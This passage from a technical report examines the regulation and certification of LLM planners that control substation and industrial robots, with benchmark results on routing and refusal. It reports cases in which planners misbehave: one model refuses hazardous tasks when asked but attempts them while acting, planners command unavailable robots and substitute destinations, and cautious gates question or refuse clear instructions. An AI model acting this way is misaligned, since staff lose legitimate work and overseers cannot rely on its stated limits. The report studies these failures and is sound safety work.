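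Manufacturers of most machines carry out this assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must take part. Four are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts, and the other two concern AI. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". The other covers machinery with such systems built in. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that a notified body is required for these categories. Applying published standards does not exempt a manufacturer from this requirement.

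If the site relies on the planner to prevent an arc, the planner may fall into the built-in category. It is not a "safety component" under the regulation, because that term covers only parts sold separately. The notified body would examine the planner and not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). With the bolt in place, the planner ensures no safety function against the arc, so the arc hazard does not put it in either AI category.

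### Whether frozen weights count as self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers an LLM with frozen weights, which learned its behaviour in training but does not learn from use. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, can support either reading.

Recital 55, in the text that the Council of the EU (2023) circulated after Parliament's vote, exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". An LLM with frozen weights meets the first condition, at least in the ordinary sense of the words, but it hardly meets the second, because nobody programmed it to execute only certain functions. Freezing the weights also leaves in place the features that made lawmakers want outside assessment. Recital 54 lists these as dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and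 connection to other systems, any of which can make harm more likely or more severe.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view. It treats training as a form of evolution whose effects appear during operation, and expects most machine learning components in machinery to face the stricter rules. Intertek has a commercial interest in this view. A good argument against it is that lawmakers could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving" if they had wanted to include every trained model. Under the narrow view, however, the law would exempt models that have stopped learning from outside assessment. This would be odd, because they are the only models that the technical guidance in TR 5469 allows inside a safety function.

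The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a maker of compliance software, reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. They did not include the chapter on AI-based safety functions, because the editorial group had not yet agreed on it. The European Commission told the expert group in April that the guide will not be binding. A manufacturer whose frozen LLM has a safety function would be wise to plan for a notified body, since the regulation gives no firm basis for omitting one.

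The same question affects some requirements that do not depend on a safety function. Under Annex III of the European Union's regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that ensures safety functions must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded and the data kept for a year. Under the broad reading, the substation planner has to stay within its defined task even with the bolt in place, so its builder would have to define that task precisely enough for someone to check whether the planner stays within it.

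### The AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. A planner can be high-risk because of the machine it controls or the site where it works. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amending law, changed the rules for both cases.

The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Between January 2027 and that date, a notified body will assess an AI safety function mainly against the regulation's existing text. The notified bodies' recommendation still refers assessors to the AI Act's requirements, because they agreed on it before the amendment.

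Annex III of the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) can make a planner high-risk because of the site where it works. The annex lists AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A substation is clearly part of electricity supply. Chemical works are not on the list, so a planner there would usually come under the machinery rules alone.

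Duties for systems on this list start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the Act originally provided. Providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no figure for accuracy. It doesn't require an outside assessor for infrastructure systems, so providers assess their own compliance. A planner with a safety function in a substation might still need assessment by a notified body because it is part of a robot.

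The European Union's July amendment rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The planner qualifies under both tests on the site without a bolt. On the site with one, the builder can describe the planner as ordinary automation, since a wrong attempt to open the switch would endanger nobody. A false report that the switch is open is harder to dismiss because it could endanger a worker. The builder's best answer is the site's rule on testing for voltage, so the planner's legal status may depend on a working practice that its builder does not control.

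The rules are less clear for a planner that is high-risk by both routes. The amended Act has a rule for products that remain in Section A of its list of product laws, but machinery has just moved to Section B. On one reading, this move exempts the planner from most of the Act.

Two further provisions affect anyone building on a commercial LLM. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system into service before the starting date, later units of the same type and model are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A planner whose underlying model changes every few months would probably lose this exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier on information and technical access. Suppliers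 of free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A builder who downloads a model such as Qwen3-4B may therefore find the agreement difficult to obtain.

The amendment also lets member states permit tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, provided they first adopt a framework of detailed rules. This could eventually allow experiments like the Korean switch-off trial, which used a panel in an ordinary building, to take place at a working site.

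### Nuclear sites and operational technology

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines for nuclear installations only where compliance might undermine nuclear safety. A robot that reads gauges in a nuclear plant's turbine hall may still need to comply, and the plant's licence holder has to satisfy the nuclear regulator as well.

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to scale their precautions to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A planner that suggests a patrol route for a person to approve would need far fewer precautions than one that operates valves unaided. The regulators expect developers to start from established safety engineering and to design the surrounding system so that the consequences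 of an AI failure stay acceptable. The principles are not binding and cover AI in general, with no separate rules for LLMs.

Government security agencies have taken a more definite position on LLMs. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment, including substations, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently. They also want people to remain responsible for safety and AI systems to have fail-safe arrangements.

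This advice to operators is not law, but a utility that ignored it would find that awkward to explain after an accident. The advice plainly counts against the design without a bolt, where every choice between check_switch and operate_switch is a safety decision. It does allow an LLM to propose actions while people and conventional devices keep control of the dangerous ones.

### Routing coverage in the rules

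All these documents set stricter requirements for planners whose failure could cause more harm, but they differ in whom they bind and how they test for that harm. Under TR 5469, the test is how the planner is technically connected to the safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is whether the planner ensures a safety function. The amended AI Act's test covers both the planner's intended purpose and the effects of its failure. An engineer can therefore satisfy one test and still face requirements under another, as in the case of the false report.

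None of these rules explicitly requires routing coverage. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy comes close, but a provider could meet it with a planner that fails on some legitimate instructions. The closest wording is in an ergonomics requirement in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including in words, and to communicate their planned actions comprehensibly. An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence under this requirement that a planner understands site staff. However, the wording does not define an adequate response or require one to every legitimate instruction.

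The rules also focus far more on harmful actions than on harmful refusals. A planner that refused every request to operate a switch would cause no electrical arcs and could pass many of these tests. But refusing could be fatal if an engineer told the robot to cut the power while a colleague was touching a live conductor.

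## What it means to cover every legitimate instruction

Refusing to cut the power to a live conductor and opening a loaded switch are different kinds of mistake. Evidence that a planner avoids one is only weak evidence that it avoids the other, so an assessor needs to define each separately.

### Two properties

Whether "Open switch 3" is legitimate depends on the load as well as the words. Let a *case*, c, be an instruction together with the state of the site when someone gives it: the load on each line, who is in which bay, who is speaking. L is the set of legitimate cases. For each case in L, R(c) is the set of acceptable plans, and π(c) is the planner's actual output. Routing coverage means that

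π(c) ∈ R(c) for every c in L.

The set R(c) usually contains several plans. If the engineer asks whether switch 3 is open, the robot may walk to bay 3, look at the switch and report, or skip the walk if it is already there. The set contains no plan that moves the switch.

The *companion property* concerns all the other cases:

π(c) ∈ {refuse, refer to a person} for every c outside L.

The person should be someone with the authority to decide, such as a shift supervisor. Asking the speaker again is weaker, because someone who is wrong about the load may simply repeat the instruction. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a checking program that aims to stop unsafe or defective commands and let legitimate ones pass.

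Clarifying questions complicate the definition. In a bay with two switches, "Open the switch" may be legitimate, but the right response is to ask which one, so R(c) must contain that question. But if R(c) contained a question in every case, a planner that always replied "Are you sure?" would have full coverage. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when a robot should execute, ask or refuse, offers a sensible limit by counting an instruction as ambiguous only if its possible readings lead to different robot actions. It sorts instructions, each paired with a description of the scene, into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. L corresponds roughly to the clear and ambiguous instructions and excludes the infeasible and unsafe ones, including those from unauthorised people.

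Random sampling will also occasionally produce a wrong plan, even for an easy case. Builders can set the temperature to zero, discard unlikely tokens or accept a small error probability. Safety standards already accept small failure probabilities for hardware, so "for every c" is the harder part of the definition.

### Planners with one property and not the other

| Planner at the substation | Routing coverage | Companion property |
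|---|---|---|
| Carries out every request correctly, whoever makes it and whatever the load | yes | no |
| Refuses everything | no | yes |
| Refuses everything outside L, but sometimes mistakes a question for a command | no | yes |
| Responds correctly in every case | yes | yes |

An obedient planner reads every gauge it should, but it also opens switch 3 under load when a visitor tells it to. One that refuses everything never causes an arc but does no work. The most misleading case is a planner that mistakes questions for commands. Asking whether switch 3 is open is legitimate even while current flows, so a planner that responds by opening the switch violates routing coverage but not the companion property. It could pass every test of refusing bad instructions and still cause an arc.

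A safety assessor therefore also needs a third property, *harmlessness*, which means that for every instruction, legitimate or not, carrying out the planner's output does no harm in the present state of the site. Harmlessness is weaker than the other two properties combined. A planner that refuses everything appears to have it, but does only if refusing cannot itself do harm.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested LLM planners for a simulated robot crew. When the input listed the robots' real skills, 96% of the proposed actions matched one of them, up from 51% without the list. This is a much weaker test than routing coverage, because a skill can exist and still be the wrong one. But without a separate program to enforce the rules, the same planners blocked none of the scenarios that contained a fault, such as an out-of-bounds destination.

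The opposite failure occurred in Derner's study. One version of the gate asked a model ten times which category an instruction belonged to, turned the votes into probabilities and chose the response with the lowest expected penalty. For two of the six model configurations, ten unanimous votes for "clear" still left a probability of 11% to 14% on the other categories. Because the gate assigned a large penalty to executing an unsafe instruction, it asked a question every time this happened. On a set of smart-home instructions, the two configurations responded with a question to 78 and 76 instructions, respectively, that the model had unanimously and correctly called clear. They never executed a clear instruction on any test set. Derner's preferred version, which also used graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, avoided this failure.

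Both properties belong to the whole planner, including how its software consults the LLM. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), researchers gave a robot arm hazardous tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. While acting, the model attempted the hazardous task in all 15 trials and completed it in four; the arm was too clumsy to complete the rest. When the researchers asked the same model to decide before the first motion, it declined all 15 hazardous tasks and none of 15 harmless ones. Certifying the model alone would miss this effect of how the software consults it.

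### Other meanings of "coverage"

A supplier can truthfully report high coverage without having measured routing coverage at all, because engineers use the word for several other things.

| Term | What it measures | What 100% leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | share of the program's code that tests have exercised | whether the planner understands a question |
| Diagnostic coverage | share of dangerous hardware failures that self-tests detect | whether a healthy computer picks the right skill |
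| Statistical coverage | how often a prediction set contains the correct answer | which member of the set the robot should act on |
| Specification coverage | share of the site's real requirements that the written rules express | whether a plan does what the speaker wanted |

In robotics, coverage can also mean the area a robot has scanned, as in *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026).

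Statistical coverage is easy to confuse with routing coverage because both concern correct answers. A *prediction set* is a set of candidate answers built to contain the correct one with a stated probability. Suppose the planner returns {check_switch, operate_switch} every time the engineer asks about switch 3. The set always contains the correct skill, so its statistical coverage is 100%. But a robot that asks for help whenever the set has two members will never check the switch on its own. As Derner points out, the guarantee applies to sets of labels, not to the consequences of the resulting actions, and it does not carry over to a new domain.

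Specification coverage matters when a program checks plans against formal rules. The verifier in *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies a plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. The paper limits the guarantee to the task description the verifier receives, so it doesn't cover errors in translating the instruction or facts missing from the model of the site. If an LLM translated "Is switch 3 open?" into the goal "switch 3 is open", a verifier could correctly approve a plan to open the switch, provided the load was off. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, cites a test of such translations by GPT-4o, now an old model. In that test, 94.4% of the model's formal task descriptions were solvable, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

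### Why nobody can write down L

A mathematical proof of routing coverage would need complete definitions of L and R(c). Whoever wrote it would have to allow for any wording and judge each sentence against the state of the site. Even if only ten yes-or-no facts mattered, such as whether a line carries load or a crew is in the bay, each sentence would produce 1,024 cases.

The planner also receives only part of that state. Suppose an engineer says "Close switch 3" on two occasions with identical sensor readings, but on one of them a worker is touching the line out of view of every camera. The planner's input is the same both times, so it must either close the switch on both occasions, which violates the companion property, or refuse on both, which violates routing coverage. The planner needs another sensor or another fact in its input, which training cannot provide.

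In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that a software agent's action is safe only if the authority it exercises lies within the authority A that the user granted, or auth(a) ⊆ A. They argue that because A is not in the text the model reads, training on texts and responses can't teach the model to respect it, so a program outside the model has to enforce it. This claim is too strong for robots, because a builder can put a list of who may order what into the planner's input, much as the Korean power-plant planner receives policies about which robot may do which work. But someone still has to write that list, and Li and Zhao count specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

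L also depends on what people mean. "Check switch 3" might be a request for its position or its temperature, and only the engineer knows which. Derner tested the labels by choosing a response to each of 608 instructions before looking at the intended response. For two sets with a written description of the robot, the site and its rules, the choices matched the labels on 197 of 200 items. For 80 everyday kitchen instructions from another dataset, they matched on 70. Derner had also excluded ambiguous kitchen items that offered a choice between interchangeable tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would just pick one. That is a reasonable judgement about R(c), but someone else could have decided differently. One person did all these checks, so they probably understate how much a shift of engineers would disagree.

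An instruction can also be only partly legitimate. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) splits an instruction into pieces, labels each one legitimate or illegitimate, and keeps the legitimate outcomes that still make sense without the rest. If switch 3 is under load, a robot told to "Open switch 3 and photograph the transformer" should only take the photograph. If it is told to "Open switch 3 and tell the crew it's open", it must do neither, because the message would be false and could kill someone. L therefore has to be defined over the separate outcomes an instruction asks for, and the planner has to identify which ones depend on each other.

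The closest written equivalent comes from the rules for human grid operators. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires in its *Transmission Operations* standard that companies running power plants or local networks comply with each operating instruction from the transmission operator. They may decline only if they physically cannot carry it out or if it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and they must report that they cannot comply. This closely matches routing coverage plus a duty to explain refusals, and NERC rates violations of either requirement "high" risk. But the standard relies on trained people to recognise what would violate a safety requirement, while a proof would have to specify those violations for every case.

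### Why a refusal usually counts as safe

A gap in coverage is plainly a safety problem when the planner misroutes a harmless question to operate_switch, because the robot then does something dangerous. The dispute is over whether false refusals, in which the robot does nothing, are also a safety problem.

The sceptics have a good argument based on the standards. IEC 61508 sets its numerical targets for dangerous failures. According to Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, the 2010 edition counts a failure as safe if it sends the system to a safe state or makes that more likely. One hardware measure, the safe failure fraction, even improves when false alarms increase. If the current sensor on the locking bolt caused ten times as many needless trips, its safe failure fraction would rise from 93% to 98%.

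When a substation robot wrongly refuses to read a gauge, it stands still, the grid stays as it was, and someone reads the gauge another way. If a builder had to treat every false refusal as a dangerous failure, the easiest remedy would be to make the planner refuse less often, which would probably also make it accept more instructions it shouldn't.

Yet the standards do not say that doing nothing is always safe. The introduction to part 4 of CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2001), the European version of IEC 61508's first edition, explains that the standard avoids the concept of "fail safe" because it has to cover complex systems, while the concept may be useful for fairly simple ones with well-defined failure modes. For process plants, IEC 61511 requires the safety specification to state how many false trips are acceptable.

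### When the instruction itself removes a hazard

"Stop" is the obvious exception, because if an arm is moving towards a worker and the planner ignores the worker's shout, the danger continues. According to Analog Devices, a failure is dangerous if it makes a safety function less likely to work when required. A site that relies on the planner to recognise "stop" must therefore count each missed command as a dangerous failure, so this instruction belongs in the safety requirements even by the sceptics' own standard.

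A system can handle stop and pause commands without passing them through the LLM. In *VoiceGuard* (2026), a system for controlling a wheelchair-mounted robot arm by voice, a local program sends these commands straight to the arm's controller without calling the model. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) also puts stop, pause, resume and safety override in a separate class from ordinary tasks.

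Isolating equipment is harder, because the robot has to know which equipment. Suppose breaker 1 can interrupt the full current to a line, and an engineer shouts "Kill the power to bay 3, Tom's on the line!" The planner has to work out that bay 3 means breaker 1, and asking a clarifying question would take seconds that Tom may not have. "Get out of bay 3" is similar if the robot is blocking the way out, since freezing would make matters worse.

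Derner's cost table shows how much such cases should change the decision. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one 4, asking about a clear one 1 and asking about an unsafe one 2. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the gate should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. Now suppose that refusing a real call for isolation is as bad as executing an unsafe instruction, so it costs 20, and that the delay from asking costs 10. With p as the probability that the call is legitimate, executing beats asking when

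20(1 − p) < 10p + 2(1 − p),

which gives p > 9/14, or about 64%. A site would have to choose its own costs, but a planner with one cautious threshold for every instruction will be too slow in an emergency.

### When standing still is the hazard

Some machines are difficult to stop safely. The basic safe stop for an electric drive removes the power that lets the motor produce force, according to a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. A walking robot that loses this power falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the *fail-passive gap*: machinery standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid is safe only while its balancing software works.

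Siemens researchers built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes. A light curtain and an emergency stop button fed a safety controller, which sent stop commands to the robot by radio. Established methods could assess everything up to the point where the command left the controller. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, two switches then cut the power, with about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid, the balancing software replaces these switches, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

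A humanoid also can't always stop at once. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, most of it spent coming to a standstill. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone would cover nearly 1.8 metres before the robot stopped, more than the width of the cell. The researchers cut the robot's communications in 12 tests, and it stayed upright in all of them. This is encouraging but far from certification evidence, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have a 7% chance of passing all 12.

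A false refusal by a walking robot is dangerous when a planner or checking program blocks an action already under way, so a builder cannot respond to every doubtful case by cutting the power. The study does not show that every false refusal is dangerous. If the planner declines a new instruction while the robot is standing, the balancing software keeps the robot upright.

A stable machine can still be dangerous if it stops in the wrong place. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about 30% of San Francisco. Over 1,500 driverless Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

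The cars do not use an LLM planner of the kind described here, but the cause is directly relevant to the companion property. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars could treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person for confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. The company had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when it had fewer cars, and is now revising it. "Refer to a person" is a safe output only if someone is free to answer, and that may not be the case for a power company's robot fleet in a storm, when many unusual situations arise together and the control room is already busy.

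### Unfinished tasks and impatient staff

If a planner refuses to continue halfway through a job, the steps the robot has already taken remain in effect. For example, a plan might be to open breaker 1, open switch 3, check that the switch is open and report. If the planner refuses to continue after opening the breaker, the line is dead but not isolated, and anyone who closes the breaker again will make it live. Ding and colleagues note a similar problem on a smaller scale, where an interruption during handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown state.

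Retrying can make this worse. Li and Zhao describe software agents built on models trained to resist hostile instructions. When a model mistakenly refused mid-task, the surrounding software retried, met the same refusal and eventually ran out of time. Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%. A planner should therefore raise its objections before the first motion wherever possible, because once a job is under way, the only legitimate instructions left may be to finish it or to put things back as they were.

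Frequent refusals may also change how people behave. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robot refusal, argues that blind obedience risks safety while outright refusal risks trust and cooperation. Staff who no longer trust the robot can reword a request until the planner accepts it, ask for a permanent override, or go into the high-voltage bay themselves, which defeats the purpose of having the robot. Insisting can occasionally work too. A cheaper version of Derner's gate executed one unsafe instruction after a scripted speaker confirmed it. One case is not enough to estimate the rate reliably, and no field study cited here measures how often substation staff would do any of this. For now, the possibility of workarounds is a good reason to monitor false refusals, but a weak basis for a numerical safety target.

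### Which instructions belong in the safety requirements

A false refusal is a safety matter if it creates a hazard or leaves one in place, and nothing else will remove the hazard in time. Whether this is the case depends on the site as much as on the instruction. For example, a robot's refusal to open breaker 1 does little harm if the control room can trip the breaker remotely within a second or two, but may be fatal if the robot is the only thing within reach of it.

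| Instruction | Result of a false refusal | Where coverage belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | motion towards a person or equipment continues | safety requirements |
| Cut the power to free a colleague | the conductor stays live | safety requirements, unless another means is fast enough |
| Leave the bay | the robot may block an escape route or a rescue crew | safety requirements wherever it can block one |
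| Finish or reverse a switching job | equipment stays half-isolated | safety requirements, unless staff can safely take over |
| Check whether switch 3 is open | staff have to test for themselves | usefulness, if they always test before touching anything |
| Read a gauge or take a photograph | someone has to get the information another way | usefulness, unless the reading gives the only warning of a hazard |

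Moving an instruction into the safety requirements makes the planner harder to certify. A planner that correctly routes 97% of calls to cut the power fails on 3% of demands, which is within the numerical range for SIL 1. But the software would still have to meet the development requirements that LLMs have trouble with. The site would do better to give these few instructions fixed wording, a button or a separate channel, and to set a response time for each.

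The other instructions still need good routing, and harmlessness applies to all of them. A request for a photograph, for example, must never cause the robot to move a switch. The operator can decide how many false refusals of these instructions to tolerate, as with any other tool, but should review that decision whenever the site changes how it uses the robot. If staff stop carrying portable gas detectors because the robot measures the gas before they enter, "measure the gas in bay 3" becomes a safety instruction.

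## How reliably present planners route instructions

Researchers have tested planners in homes, laboratories and simulations, but no published test measures routing coverage at a working power station or substation. The planners' error rates range from zero to well over half, depending on the planner and the kind of error measured. Four kinds of error need separate figures because a change that reduces one often increases another.

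| Error | What the planner does | Example at the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | responds to a legitimate instruction with the wrong skill, object, parameter or plan | opens switch 3 when the engineer asked whether it was open |
| False refusal | refuses or blocks a legitimate instruction | will not read a gauge |
| Missed refusal | carries out an instruction it should have refused | opens switch 3 under load because a visitor said so |
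| Invented skill | calls a skill the robot does not have | calls reset_relay, which is not on the list |

Benchmarks often count a needless question together with a false refusal, although a question usually costs much less.

### Choosing the skill and the robot

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* reports the most direct test of routing. It describes an assistant that controls several robots from the company Astribot. The developers tested seven language models as the assistant's router, using 483 formal and colloquial utterances in Chinese and English. The utterances were physical tasks, questions about the current scene or state, control commands such as stop and pause, and remarks not meant for a robot. The router had to name the skill, the robot and any missing information.

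| Model | Correct skill (198 requests) | Correct robot (65 requests that named one) | Non-robot remarks rejected (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.9% | 87.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 83.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4% | 83.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.3% | 86.2% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.3% | 27.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3% | 50.8% | 97.4% |

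The five large models chose the wrong skill for about 6 to 11% of requests, close to the best result for the Korean power-plant planner. They did worse at choosing the robot, with 7 to 11 errors in 65 requests, even though each of those requests explicitly mentioned a robot. If GPT-5.5's two kinds of error were independent, it would get both the skill and the robot right about 82% of the time. The study does not score parameters such as the object or place, so the share of requests handled entirely correctly could be even lower.

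A site that wants to freeze its model and run it locally might well choose one the size of Qwen3.5-4B, as the Korean nuclear trial did. Qwen3.5-4B picked the skill almost as well as the large models, but a buyer who saw only that score would miss that it identified the right robot in just 18 of 65 requests and treated 22 of 115 ordinary remarks as requests to a robot.

The published figures also don't show which skills the models confused. Taking a photograph instead of a thermal image wastes a few minutes, while confusing check_switch with operate_switch could cause an arc, yet each would count as one error out of 198.

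### Stop and pause commands

The developers published no separate score for the control commands, but their system handles explicit stop commands without planning. Its first stage compares the words with fixed text patterns, which took about a millisecond in the five calls they timed.

The timing is excellent, but it does not show how many ways of saying "stop" the patterns recognise. If "Whoa, hold it!" matches none of them, the words go to a small classifier, which takes a median of 0.4 seconds, and may then go to the full router, which takes 3.6 seconds with the deployed model. In those four seconds, an arm moving at 250 mm/s, the speed limit for the lighter class of industrial arm, would travel a metre. An assessor would therefore want to know how often the patterns miss a real stop command in tests with people who are startled and shouting.

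### Rewording the same instruction

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a planner of the same name with another called RoboClaw. MobiAgent builds its plans from a fixed catalogue of short skills, such as "pick up" and "place", whereas RoboClaw describes each subtask in free text. Both planners used GPT-5.4, started from the same camera image, and received four household tasks, each in three phrasings with the same meaning.

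Asked to put three drink cans in the kitchen bin, RoboClaw produced plans of 6, 12 and 3 subtasks, while MobiAgent produced plans of 12 each time. MobiAgent's plans varied in length on two of the other three tasks, with 10, 9 and 10 subtasks for one and 7, 7 and 10 for the other. Averaged over the four tasks, the longest and shortest plans differed by 3.25 subtasks for RoboClaw and 1 for MobiAgent.

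These counts are a weak measure of correct routing. All three of RoboClaw's plans put all three cans in the bin, and the longest only split the work into smaller steps. MobiAgent's task was to fetch two bottles of beer, but its two matching seven-step plans fetched only one. The third phrasing produced a longer plan, which was correct. MobiAgent chooses each next step as it works, so it might have detected the missing bottle in practice. But a substation planner with the same fault could consistently check only switch 3 when an engineer asks about switches 3 and 4.

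A better test would compare what each plan achieves and generate several plans for each phrasing. Liu and colleagues show only one plan per phrasing, so some of the variation may come from random sampling instead of the wording.

### Invented skills and silent substitutions

Giving a planner the list of real skills makes it invent fewer, but does not prevent all faulty steps. In *Physical Agentic AI*, GPT-5.4 mini planned missions for a simulated drone and rover in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a fault. Without the list, 53% of the steps it sent to the robots were faulty, either because they named something that did not exist or because the state of the mission ruled them out. With the list, 96% of proposed actions matched a real skill, but 23% of the steps sent to the robots were still faulty. Adding the mission's rules to the prompt as well made no difference.

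A repeat of the test used stand-ins for the hardware of a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The list raised the use of real skills from 9% to 91%, but 29% of the steps sent were faulty.

In the simulation with the rules in the prompt, the planner sent all eight faulty steps, and six of them moved a robot. The other two failed only because the navigation software rejected their malformed destinations. The planner commanded robots that the system had marked as unavailable. One rover drove towards a point outside its permitted area until the five-minute time limit ran out. When the drone's report of a position was corrupt, the planner could take an approximate position from the surrounding text and send the rover there. The researchers had put faults into 40% of their scenarios, so the 23% figure does not predict performance in ordinary operation, but it does show that the planner seldom detected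 faults. A separate rule-based program blocked every faulty step.

Giving the planner more information also changed the kind of error it made. The researchers asked for a red cube to go to "the rooftop helipad", a place that was not on the map. Without a list of skills, the planner invented a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the helipad as the destination. With the full set of skills, places and rules, it sent the robot to "dropoff", a real place that was not in the request. The researchers call this *retrieval-induced substitution*.

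A simple check of names catches the first two errors but misses the third. For example, if someone at the substation misreads a label and asks for "switch 13", the robot might open switch 3. The paper gives no rate for such substitutions, although they are much harder to detect than the invented skills they replace.

### The price of caution

A planner can avoid some of these mistakes by asking or refusing before it plans. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, built one that does this. An LLM first scores the instruction from 0 to 1 on three risks: that it is ambiguous (sₐ), that it refers to something that does not exist (sₕ), and that it contradicts the map (s꜀). A program combines the scores:

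R = 0.3sₐ + 0.4sₕ + 0.3s꜀

It rejects the instruction if sₕ exceeds 0.8 or s꜀ exceeds 0.85, and asks a question if sₐ exceeds 0.4. Otherwise it executes when R is at most 0.3, asks when R is between 0.3 and 0.7, and rejects when R is higher. The separate limits matter because averaging can hide one serious problem. A request for a missing object, with sₕ at 0.9 and the other scores at zero, gives an R of only 0.36, which on its own would lead to a question instead of a rejection.

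The researchers tested the planner on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 instructions for a robot in one simulated flat. For comparison, a simpler planner gave the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, the instruction and a description of the objects, without any risk scores. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Instructions | Correct response | Total | Risk-scoring planner | Simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
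| One valid destination | correct plan | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Several valid destinations | correct plan | 61 | 26 | 49 |
| Ambiguous | ask | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| Object does not exist | reject | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Contradicts the map | reject | 30 | 29 | 26 |

On the 61 instructions with several destinations, the risk-scoring planner was right 43% of the time and the simple planner 80%. Sobczak and colleagues attribute the drop to the risk-scoring planner's caution, but this seems to explain only half of it. The risk-scoring planner declined or questioned 17 instructions, compared with 4 for the simple planner. It also misrouted more of the instructions it attempted, getting 18 of 44 wrong, compared with 8 of 57. Some of those 18 plans may have been acceptable, because the benchmark allows only one sequence of destinations for each instruction.

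Over the whole test, the risk-scoring planner gave the intended response to 13 more of the 111 doubtful instructions but held back on 15 more of the 95 valid ones. This trade-off would be poor for gauge readings. It could be worthwhile for switch operations, where a wrong action is far worse than a question, provided that the planner does not also make more mistakes in the plans it carries out.

Larger models show the same tension. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. In most tasks, a model received an instruction and one frame from an AI-generated video, then chose whether to proceed, refuse, ask, or proceed with safeguards.

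| Model | Safe tasks it restricted | Tasks where it went ahead but should have refused, asked or added safeguards | Harmful tasks it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
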